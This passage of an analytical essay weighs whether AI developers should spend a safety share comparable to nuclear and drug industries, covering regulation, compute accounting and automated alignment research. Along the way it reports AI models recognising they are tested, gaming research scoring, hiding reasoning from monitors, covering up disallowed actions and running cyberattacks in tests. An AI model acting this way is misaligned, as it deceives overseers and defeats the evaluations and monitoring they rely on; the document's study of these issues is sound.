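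Companies often accept such changes because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort than adding the equipment. Much of the British industry is also close to a monopoly, so companies have little financial reason to object. The regulator may not have a clear idea of the costs its decisions impose either. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* listed improving ONR's knowledge of these costs as an area to consider.

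Fingleton wants to replace gross disproportion with a test of whether a measure is proportionate to the risk. If that reduced the factor in HSE's example from 10 to 2, the company's maximum required spending would fall from about £93,000 to £19,000, although an explosion would be no less likely. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is taking forward all of the taskforce's recommendations. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the expected completion date, but Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress by September.

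Critics of these reforms think some of the supposed waste is real protection. The AI Now Institute defends the assumption behind the radiation targets, that risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is free of risk. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation supports this model, and the institute argues that rival models, in which low doses are harmless or even beneficial, lack good evidence from people. A US executive order of May 2025 called the model unscientific without offering a tested replacement. The NRC has since proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules to carry out the order, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. In Britain, Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that those pushing for deregulation rely on assumption and play down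 safety risks.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The calculation for Hitachi's filter uses the same model that the AI Now Institute defends, and the benefit is still tiny. Someone can therefore believe that every dose carries some risk and still think that British companies pay too much to avoid the smallest ones. But Fingleton's case studies don't cite their evidence, partly to protect the people who spoke to the taskforce, and a handful of bad decisions can't show how much of a reactor's cost is waste. Nobody has shown what fraction of safety spending achieves nothing, but if it were a third at a plant with a 25 percent share, removing it would lower the share to about 18 percent.

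### Whether companies spend too little

An industry's share can also be too low. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that years of cuts and reorganisation had weakened the Ministry of Defence's attention to airworthiness. It also found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, so some of the money spent on safety had achieved very little.

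An entire industry can neglect the same precaution. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. HSE likewise warns companies not to assume that a universal practice in their industry is good enough. Common practice in an industry doesn't prove that its own members are careful enough, so it is weak evidence of what another industry needs.

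### What societies have been willing to pay

A defender of Premise 2 could accept these objections and still think the shares are informative. The shares emerged from decades in which accidents killed people, victims sued, voters demanded safer products and companies complained about the cost. They might therefore show what societies are willing to pay for safety, even though nobody planned them. The engineer Chauncey Starr, whom the AI Now Institute credits with formalising the first frameworks for analysing nuclear risk, reasoned similarly in 1969. He assumed that society had found an acceptable balance between the benefits and risks of technology by trial and error, and used past accident statistics to estimate where that balance lay.

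Starr, however, compared risks with benefits, not safety budgets with total budgets. The British rules also reveal a price for reducing risk. In the example above, both owners must pay up to ten times the value of the harm they prevent, but the safety share is 30 percent at Northgate and 4 percent at Southgate. Knowing exactly what people would pay to prevent a death still wouldn't give a safety share, because the share also depends on how dangerous the product is and how cheaply engineers can make it safer.

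Past spending is also an unreliable guide to what people would pay. According to the AI Now Institute, fallout from nuclear weapons tests turned the public against radiation from any source, so some of the pressure on power companies came from fear of bombs. Compensation law may have reduced the pressure on them. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American nuclear companies can owe after an accident, so they never faced the full cost of the worst disasters. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* predicts that wider use of evidence-based values for preventing deaths would increase safety work in some areas and curb it in others, which suggests that existing spending doesn't reflect one consistent judgement. If the old rules showed what people were willing to pay, current attempts to loosen them in Britain and the United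 States might show that people are now willing to pay less.

The reply therefore gives little support to the strong reading, that the industry share is the right target for AI developers. To justify a target of 25 percent, we would need some reason to think that AI developers face about the same danger as a nuclear company and can reduce it at about the same cost, and the history of nuclear regulation can't provide that reason.

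The comparison with these industries gives more support to the weak reading, on which a low share is only a warning sign. When products could kill many people, governments repeatedly made companies take precautions that many would probably not have paid for voluntarily. An AI developer that says its products could be as dangerous, but spends very little on making them safe, is unusual and can reasonably be expected to explain why. ONR has its inspectors ask a nuclear company what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it shouldn't do that, whatever its safety share. An AI developer with a low share would need as good an answer as Southgate's owner, who could point to a safer process and evidence that it works.

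## Compliance with known standards compared with unsolved research

Premise 3 says that AI safety work is similar enough to safety work in other industries for their share of spending to carry over. The main objection is that those industries mostly pay to apply methods they already have, while AI developers still have to discover many of theirs. It has three steps:

1. A company that complies with an existing standard knows what to do, can estimate the cost, and can tell when it has finished.
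2. Much AI safety research has no known method, no cost that anyone can estimate and no clear finishing point.
3. So a share of spending that buys compliance in another industry may not buy safety at an AI developer.

A reactor's containment building fits the first step well. Engineers can calculate the pressure it must withstand, a contractor can quote a price, and a pressure test shows whether the finished building leaks. The quote may be far too low, as it often was for American reactors, but nobody doubts that enough time and money will produce a containment building.

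Suppose a developer wants to be sure that a model more capable than the developer's staff won't pursue other goals once they stop checking its work. Nobody can estimate the cost, because nobody knows what the work would involve. Doubling the budget might bring a solution sooner, or it might just fund more ideas that fail.

### A cheap method and an expensive search

Suppose two developers, Calder and Fenwick, each spend $10 billion a year on R&D. Calder has a training method that reliably stops its models from deceiving people, and applying it costs $500 million a year, or 5 percent. Fenwick spends $4 billion a year, or 40 percent, on research that hasn't yet produced such a method. Calder's models are safer, but a critic with a 25 percent target would praise Fenwick and tell Calder to spend another $2 billion.

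The two chemical plants in the earlier example also had very different shares, but both met the same standard, and an inspector could confirm it. No known amount of spending would get Fenwick to Calder's position. Without a test that shows Calder's method works, outsiders also can't distinguish Calder from a developer that spends 5 percent and is merely confident in its own method.

Fenwick's spending may still be worthwhile. If one of its projects succeeds after four years and $16 billion, any developer that learns the method might be able to apply it for $500 million a year. Fenwick's own share could then fall from 40 percent to 5 while its models became safer. Calder's cheap method may even have come from someone else's expensive search. A high share can therefore make more sense before a method exists than afterwards, which is the opposite of what one would infer from a fixed benchmark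 taken from mature industries.

### Work that already has methods

Some AI safety work is much closer to Calder's position than to Fenwick's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), an assessment of its own models, covers the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It also covers sandboxes that limit what a model can reach during training and testing, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block dangerous actions.

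Much of this is ordinary computer security, and a security team can design defences against a specified type of attacker. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* cites a scale from the research organisation RAND with five levels of attacker, from an amateur with about $1,000 to a state with a budget of $1 billion. A developer that wants to stop attackers at the third level can ask specialists to price the defences, then hire other specialists to try to break in.

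Misuse filters also have a workable method, since engineers can check a filter by sending it requests that it should block and counting how many get through. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had adopted strong biological safeguards after concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with dangerous biology. He added that it had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

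AI developers can also fail to check that their safeguards are working. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, and revised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk as a result. The comparison with older industries works well here, because a power plant can also leave a protective system out of action without noticing, and the remedy in both cases is more frequent checks, which cost a predictable amount.

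Known methods could also require a great deal of money. Schons proposes testing for misuse on the scale of a vaccine trial. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups with $1 million each could get dangerous help from a model, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts, for the same reason that a vaccine trial needs about 3,000 people. At $1 million per attempt, the trial would cost $3 billion, compared with about $30 million for the vaccine trial. If Larkfield, the invented company with an $8 billion R&D budget, paid for one such trial from that budget, its safety share would rise from 7.5 percent to 45 percent. So a developer could reach a very high share without searching for unknown methods. But the trial would only test for people misusing the model, and would reveal little about what the model might do by itself.

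### Tests that stop working

Evaluations also count as assurance when a developer runs an established test, but a test can become useless as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. One reason, according to the blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report, is that the company's best task-based tests in this area have saturated. Once every new model scores near the maximum, a test can't show how much more capable the latest one is.

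A model can also recognise that it is being tested. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described one case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, and found none, but the model had realised it was in a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently under test, but engineers had programmed them to, and investigators could look for the code, whereas nobody at Anthropic had written instructions for Sonnet to behave well only in tests.

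Even experts with good access can disagree about what the results mean. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quoted one of Anthropic's thresholds for concern about automated AI research as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached this threshold. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Measuring a doubling requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

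| Type of work | Is there a known method? | Can a developer estimate the cost? | Is there a finishing point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for a stated level of attacker |
| Filtering misuse | Mostly | Yes | Partly, since attackers find new tricks |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Partly | For each test | Only while the tests remain informative |
| Showing that a model has no harmful hidden goals | No | No | No |

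### Misalignment as an unsolved problem

The objection is strongest for the last row of the table, because companies can't comply with a standard that nobody knows how to write. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, says that researchers haven't yet agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. She worries that much of the talk about auditing companies' safety claims comes too early.

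Anthropic nevertheless argues in its August report that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, its analysis of how it trained the newer ones, and direct tests. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their capabilities or behaviour may change suddenly as they grow. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to cybersecurity incidents involving its models, some of which had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

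Three METR researchers examined this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

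The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers judged the written argument and not everything the company knows. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed during the company's review. If those conclusions are right, the low risk in July was mostly not due to safety spending. The risk could grow with the next model even if Anthropic's safety share stayed the same.

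Training methods have a similar weakness. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, a developer might train a model to admit mistakes when it writes code, then find that it still hides them when it manages someone's email. If training doesn't generalise well, the developer has to find each situation and train for it separately. The developer can't list all these situations in advance, so the cost is very hard to estimate.

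A safety method that works now can also stop working. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Developers may have to pay for new methods just to maintain their current level of oversight.

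In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. evhub wrote this before the incidents of 2026, which according to Lindsey included cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that researchers running experiments designed to provoke such behaviour can neither fully explain why it emerges nor confidently prevent it.

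Premise 3 is therefore reasonable for security and misuse filters, weaker for evaluations, and weakest for misalignment. Accounting for this difference can make AI developers look worse. Suppose Larkfield spends $400 million of its $600 million safety budget on assurance and the rest on research. If other industries' figures cover only compliance and assurance, the comparable figure for Larkfield is 5 percent of R&D instead of 7.5 percent, which widens the gap that critics complain about.

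The weight of the objection also depends on which kind of work matters most. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction when judging Anthropic. If AI safety mainly requires operational excellence and people who care about it, he thinks the company has some operations to fix but can probably succeed. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks the outlook is grim for every developer.

### Replies to the objection

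The most direct reply is that unsolved problems call for more spending, since a developer that doesn't know how to make a dangerous product safe has more work to do than one that does. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, listed open research problems when they called for spending at least a third of R&D budgets on safety. The reply is right that the objection doesn't excuse spending little. But the right amount depends on the marginal return, which is how much the next unit of spending reduces risk, and any formula that sets a budget from a problem's difficulty has to assume something about that return. An unsolved problem could justify 60 percent if money brings rapid progress, or much less if the only promising projects already have all the staff they can use. The reply therefore supports spending more, but it doesn't show that 25 percent is the right amount.

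A developer can also respond to an unsolved problem by waiting. When a drug company can't show that a drug is safe enough, the regulator keeps it off the market, however much the company has spent. Cotra notes that after a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve safety. A delay like that might cost a developer billions in lost sales without adding anything to its safety budget.

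Defenders of the comparison can also point out that drug development is uncertain research. In Schons's breakdown, failed candidates account for a third of the cost of an approved drug, and companies can't know beforehand which candidates will fail. Older industries therefore do more than comply with known standards. But drug companies usually have a fairly well-established method for finding out whether a candidate works. They can give the drug to one group of patients and a placebo to another, and calculate in advance how many patients they need. In AI safety research, the test method itself can fail, as it did when Sonnet scored zero for misalignment.

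Regulators approve drugs for particular groups of patients, and companies must test again if they change the drug or the patients it is for. Schons thinks AI developers should likewise narrow the uses of their models until they can collect conclusive safety data. That would turn some research problems into assurance work. A model that can only summarise insurance claims needs far less testing than one that can browse the web, send email and spend money.

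Restricting what customers can do with models would do less about the models that developers use themselves. In its report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models less likely to come from outside customers than from use inside the company. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff already use an unreleased model heavily to write software and generate training data. Restricting that use might be sensible, but it would slow the company's own research, and the delay wouldn't be counted as safety spending.

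### Industries in their formative years

It might be fairer to compare AI developers with these industries when they were young. Schons notes that drug companies and others took most of a century to develop their methods, and that patients suffered in the meantime. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. The company hadn't tested the mixture for toxicity, and the law didn't require it to. A few cheap animal tests would have revealed the danger. This early disaster had little to do with unsolved research, because the company had neglected a method that already existed, as an AI developer does if it leaves a misuse filter switched off.

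Early reactor safety is closer to misalignment. By the late 1960s, American engineers could no longer assume that a containment building would hold if the fuel in the largest reactors melted, so they relied on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown. Nobody had tested that cooling in a real reactor accident. In small experiments in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency water escaped through the broken pipe instead of reaching the simulated core. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, held long hearings and settled its cooling requirements at the end of 1973. A larger test facility in Idaho first simulated a major pipe break with a nuclear-heated core in 1978, when dozens of commercial reactors were already running.

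The nuclear industry once had to pay for safety research without knowing what it would find. ptd's figure of 20 to 30 percent can't show how much it spent, because the figure is a share of what a plant costs to build, and the government paid for much of the early research. A true share for those years would have to combine the companies' accounts with the Commission's research budget. That share might also be a bad example to follow, since companies were selling reactors before researchers had finished testing a system that was supposed to prevent a disaster.

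The Commission handled the uncertainty by requiring companies to use deliberately pessimistic assumptions in their calculations. AI developers can similarly assume that a model is trying to cause harm and ask whether their monitoring and restrictions would stop it. But reactor engineers understood the physics well enough to know which assumptions were pessimistic. Nobody knows how long this approach will work for AI. According to the essay *Returning to ARC*, even people who are optimistic about controlling models in this way usually expect it to fail at some point, when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out.

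### Whether developers could use the money

Even if more research is desirable, developers may struggle to spend much more on it usefully, possibly because there are too few researchers. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2026 that exciting directions for alignment research far outnumbered the researchers they had to pursue them. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers are trying to work out the internal mechanisms of models. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 for a more practical branch of interpretability. These rough figures cover two research areas and leave out many others who work on AI safety.

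Raising Larkfield's safety share from 7.5 percent to 25 percent of R&D would take another $1.4 billion a year. If each additional researcher costs $2 million, including compute, that would pay for 700 people, more than twice the upper estimates for both areas combined. Larkfield could hire some of them away from universities and other developers, but that would raise its own share more than the world's supply of safety research. It could also retrain engineers who work on capabilities, which would take time but might slow capabilities research.

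Good ideas may be scarce too, even if there is plenty to try. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where it could measure its progress. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. Neither change proves that the earlier work was a waste, and Lindsey's team moved partly because recent incidents had created urgent work. But the return on a research programme is evidently hard to predict, even for the people running it.

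Spreading money across many approaches would help less if the approaches all fail for the same reason. *Returning to ARC* describes this as likely, because several current methods depend on people being able to recognise bad behaviour. Suppose a developer funds five methods that each have a 50 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 3 percent. If the methods all depend on the same assumption, that chance could be close to 50 percent, and the last four methods would add almost nothing.

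### Automating safety research

AI systems could ease the shortage of researchers by doing some of the work. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People may face a similar problem when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

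The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. As Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the main task was to train a small model to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The "strong" student had about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its "weak" teacher had half a billion. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

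gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher gets 60 percent of the answers right and a student trained on correct answers gets 80 percent, a student that learns from the teacher and gets 70 percent has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. The agents recovered 97 percent within five days, over 800 cumulative hours of work. The run cost about $18,000, which is $22 per hour of agent work and 0.003 percent of Larkfield's safety budget.

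The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers were tuning established methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that people also chose the problem and wrote the scoring system. The agents progressed faster and reached a better result when the researchers gave each one a different direction. Without that guidance, they soon settled on a few similar ideas.

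The agents' methods didn't always carry over to other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. A third method had recovered 78 percent of the gap in the original task. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method badly, and they didn't try some more sophisticated versions.

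The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the teacher. On the coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. Limiting submissions stopped this cheating only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

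A later experiment dealt with some of these weaknesses. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score across the problems. On deception they averaged 85 percent, compared with 20 percent for methods proposed by six experienced researchers. But the human researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing the results, while the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run.

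This time the methods also worked on tests that the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the gap, close to the 72 percent that Anthropic achieved in the released model. These results are encouraging after the failure in April and suggest that poor generalisation isn't inevitable. But Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

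A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

If agents can do safety research this cheaply, a developer could do much more of it without raising its safety share. It could also use a larger budget than it could with human researchers alone. At $22 an hour, running one agent all year costs about $193,000, so Larkfield's additional $1.4 billion would pay for roughly 7,000 agents for a year. Research on the largest models would cost more per agent than the April experiment, which used very small ones.

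The harder limit is finding work whose results someone can check. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly because people might miss an agent's mistakes on problems that are harder to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. Larkfield could rent its 7,000 agents immediately, but it would still need people who can design those evaluations.

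## What share AI developers spend, and how far it can be measured

Premise 4 is that AI developers' safety share is much lower than other industries', and that outsiders can measure it on the same basis. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. No other frontier developer has published a comparable measurement, although OpenAI once pledged 20 percent of its compute to a safety project. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest, critics have to rely on outsiders' estimates, headcounts and lists of publications.

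### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published the figure on 17 September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley reports that the company explained its methods so that other developers could measure the same things, and that it wanted to narrow the gap between what developers and the public know. It also hoped that tracking compute would show where developers focus their efforts and how that changes. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed possible uses such as reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. All of these uses involve following one developer over time or comparing developers that count in the same way, so none requires a comparison with another industry.

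The figure is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. It probably also excludes salaries, payments to outside testers, and the classifiers that check customers' conversations with Claude for misuse. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical breakdown, safety work that uses 4 percent of total compute is about 6 percent of R&D compute. Adding the misuse classifiers to both the safety work and the R&D total raises the share to 11 percent.

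A single week may also be unusual. A large training run that week would lower the safety share even if the safety teams used their normal amount of compute.

Counting chip-hours can give the wrong share, because developers own several generations of chips. If safety teams use 60,000 hours on old chips and everyone else uses 940,000 hours on new ones, safety teams use 6 percent of the hours. If each new chip does two and a half times as much work per hour, they use only 2.5 percent of the computing. Dean and Larsen would convert all chips to a common unit before adding up hours. They think strong auditing could limit the error in a company's compute accounts to about 6 percent, even if the company tried to mislead the auditor. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the possible error is as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

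Outsiders may soon be able to check Anthropic's number, though the public may not see the evidence they use. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations to monitor measurements like this one, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A detailed list of the projects behind a compute share could raise the same concern, since competitors would learn what Anthropic is working on.

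### From compute to money

The industry figures are shares of money, so a fair comparison has to convert Anthropic's compute share into a share of spending. That requires two more numbers, which are compute's share of the R&D budget and safety's share of the staff costs:

safety share of R&D money = (compute's share of R&D × safety's share of compute) + (staff's share of R&D × safety's share of staff costs)

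Suppose compute is 80 percent of a developer's R&D spending and staff the other 20 percent. If safety takes 6 percent of the compute and 20 percent of the staff costs, then:

(0.80 × 6%) + (0.20 × 20%) = 4.8% + 4% = 8.8%

Staff add almost as much to total safety spending as compute does, although staff are a much smaller part of the developer's overall budget. The share of compute spent on safety can therefore understate a developer's safety effort when used alone.

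The same formula shows how far safety's share of compute can differ from its share of R&D spending. If a developer with this budget gives safety 6 percent of its compute, safety's share of spending is between 4.8 percent, if none of the staff work on it, and 24.8 percent, if all of them do. If compute were only 60 percent of R&D spending, the range would be 3.6 to 43.6 percent, so outsiders need to know how the budget is divided before they can learn much from the compute share.

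The split between compute and staff costs can also change safety's share of spending. If compute grows from 80 to 90 percent of R&D spending, while safety keeps 6 percent of the compute and 20 percent of the staff costs, safety's share of the total falls from 8.8 percent to 7.4 percent. The fall would come from buying more chips for all teams, but a critic might take it as a sign that the company had become less interested in safety.

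American accounting rules require a company to report its total R&D spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026, ahead of its initial public offering. Mowshowitz went through the filing closely, and his ten main takeaways cover revenue, cash and compute commitments but include no figure for safety spending. He also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing.

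Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty that bears on safety. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. That duty doesn't set an amount to spend on safety. A company selling shares may also not want to emphasise its safety budget, since a large one could reassure critics but worry investors.

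### Work that serves two purposes

Every calculation so far depends on identifying which work is for safety. Much of that work also has a commercial purpose, and the rule for dividing its cost between the two can change the safety share more than any of the adjustments above.

A developer might train a coding agent to ask permission before it deletes files. Customers want this because lost files are expensive. Safety researchers want it because an agent that takes drastic steps without permission could do far more damage once it has more power. A single training run serves both purposes, and no part of it is only for safety. An accountant could classify the spending by the project's stated purpose, but the company chooses how to describe its projects. The accountant could instead count only the extra compute, which might be close to zero if the training just adds some examples to a run that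 was going ahead anyway. The vaccine trial discussed earlier raised the same difficulty, since the same patients provided evidence of both safety and efficacy.

Safety's share of security spending is a little easier to estimate. Protecting a model's weights keeps a thief from removing its safeguards, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. A developer with no interest in safety would still pay for locks and passwords, but it might not pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service. The extra cost of those stronger defences, beyond ordinary commercial security, is a reasonable estimate of what the company spends on security for safety's sake. Most of that money goes to staff and equipment, so little of it would show up in a figure for safety's share of compute.

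Misuse filters are clearly for safety, but a better filter can use less compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude answers a user, the system adds a short instruction to judge whether the conversation is harmful, and Claude produces a brief assessment and a priority score for human review. Claude has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results, so the assessment adds only the instruction and a few words of output. For a conversation of 20,000 tokens (pieces of words), that might be 150 more tokens, while a separate classifier would have to process all 20,000.

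On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Anthropic uses it in addition to its other safeguards, so it doesn't reduce the company's safety compute. But a developer that replaced an expensive classifier with a similar method would report a lower safety share, even if the new method caught more misuse. The developer might also need more staff to review false alarms, because a 1 percent error rate means 10,000 of them in every million harmless conversations.

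The method also improves as Claude becomes more capable, because the same model holds the conversation and assesses it. Capabilities R&D is therefore responsible for some of the improvement in monitoring, but no one would count a whole training run as safety spending for that reason.

Most people would count interpretability as safety research, but a tool that shows why a model deceives its users might also show why it gets sums wrong, and the company could use that to improve its products. Dean and Larsen's rule classifies work as capabilities R&D if it has any positive effect on capabilities, so an interpretability team's work would no longer count as safety research if its findings improved the model's capabilities.

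An invented developer with 100 units of R&D compute shows how much these decisions matter together:

| Use of R&D compute | Units | Counted as safety: strict rule | Counted as safety: half of mixed work | Counted as safety: broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment experiments with no product use | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interpretability that also helps fix products | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
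| Training that makes models safer and more useful | 12 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| All other R&D | 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Safety share** | **100** | **5%** | **11.5%** | **18%** |

Nearly all of the difference comes from training. A developer's safety share can more than triple without any change in its researchers' work, so if one company reported 6 percent and another 15 percent, the figures wouldn't show which does more safety work.

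### Why some definitions over-count capabilities

Westover and Sheffield want to limit the compute that goes to capabilities, and they set three requirements for defining capabilities work. Restricting the activities the definition covers should substantially slow AI progress, the definition should still work when companies relabel or adjust their projects to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They note that classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. They prefer a narrower definition because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information.

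They accept some over-counting of capabilities work because under-counting it would undermine a limit more. Suppose a rule lets a developer use 60 units for capabilities, and 10 units of its work are hard to classify. If those 10 units improve capabilities but count as safety, the developer can do 70 units of capabilities work and the limit fails. If they are harmless but count as capabilities, the developer has to give up 10 units of something else, which is wasteful, but the limit still holds.

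Someone who wants to know how much a developer does for safety has no such reason to prefer one mistake over the other. Westover and Sheffield don't claim to measure perfectly what improves capabilities, and what remains after they subtract capabilities work isn't a measure of safety effort. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which makes sense for slowing AI down but would leave out theoretical work that needs only a laptop. They also suggest that, if the definition proves too hard to apply, a simpler version could drop the exemption for narrow safety work. That work would then count as capabilities work, and the measured safety share could fall to zero.

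AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a minimum share of compute for safety, with auditors checking that companies publish the code and results of that work instead of judging whether each project is about safety. The reasoning is that a company would gain little from hiding capabilities work in the safety share if it had to publish everything done there.

Schons's pharmaceutical figures count safety spending broadly, since they include whole clinical trials. Part of the gap between those figures and a strict count at an AI company will therefore come from different counting rules.

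### Estimates, headcounts and publications

Schons's figure for AI companies, a "low single-digit" percentage, dates from November 2024, well before Anthropic published anything similar, and is best read as an informed guess. It is compatible with the 6 percent figure, because a developer could give safety 6 percent of R&D compute and still spend only 2 or 3 percent of revenue on it. Spending on safety could also have changed in the two years between the figures.

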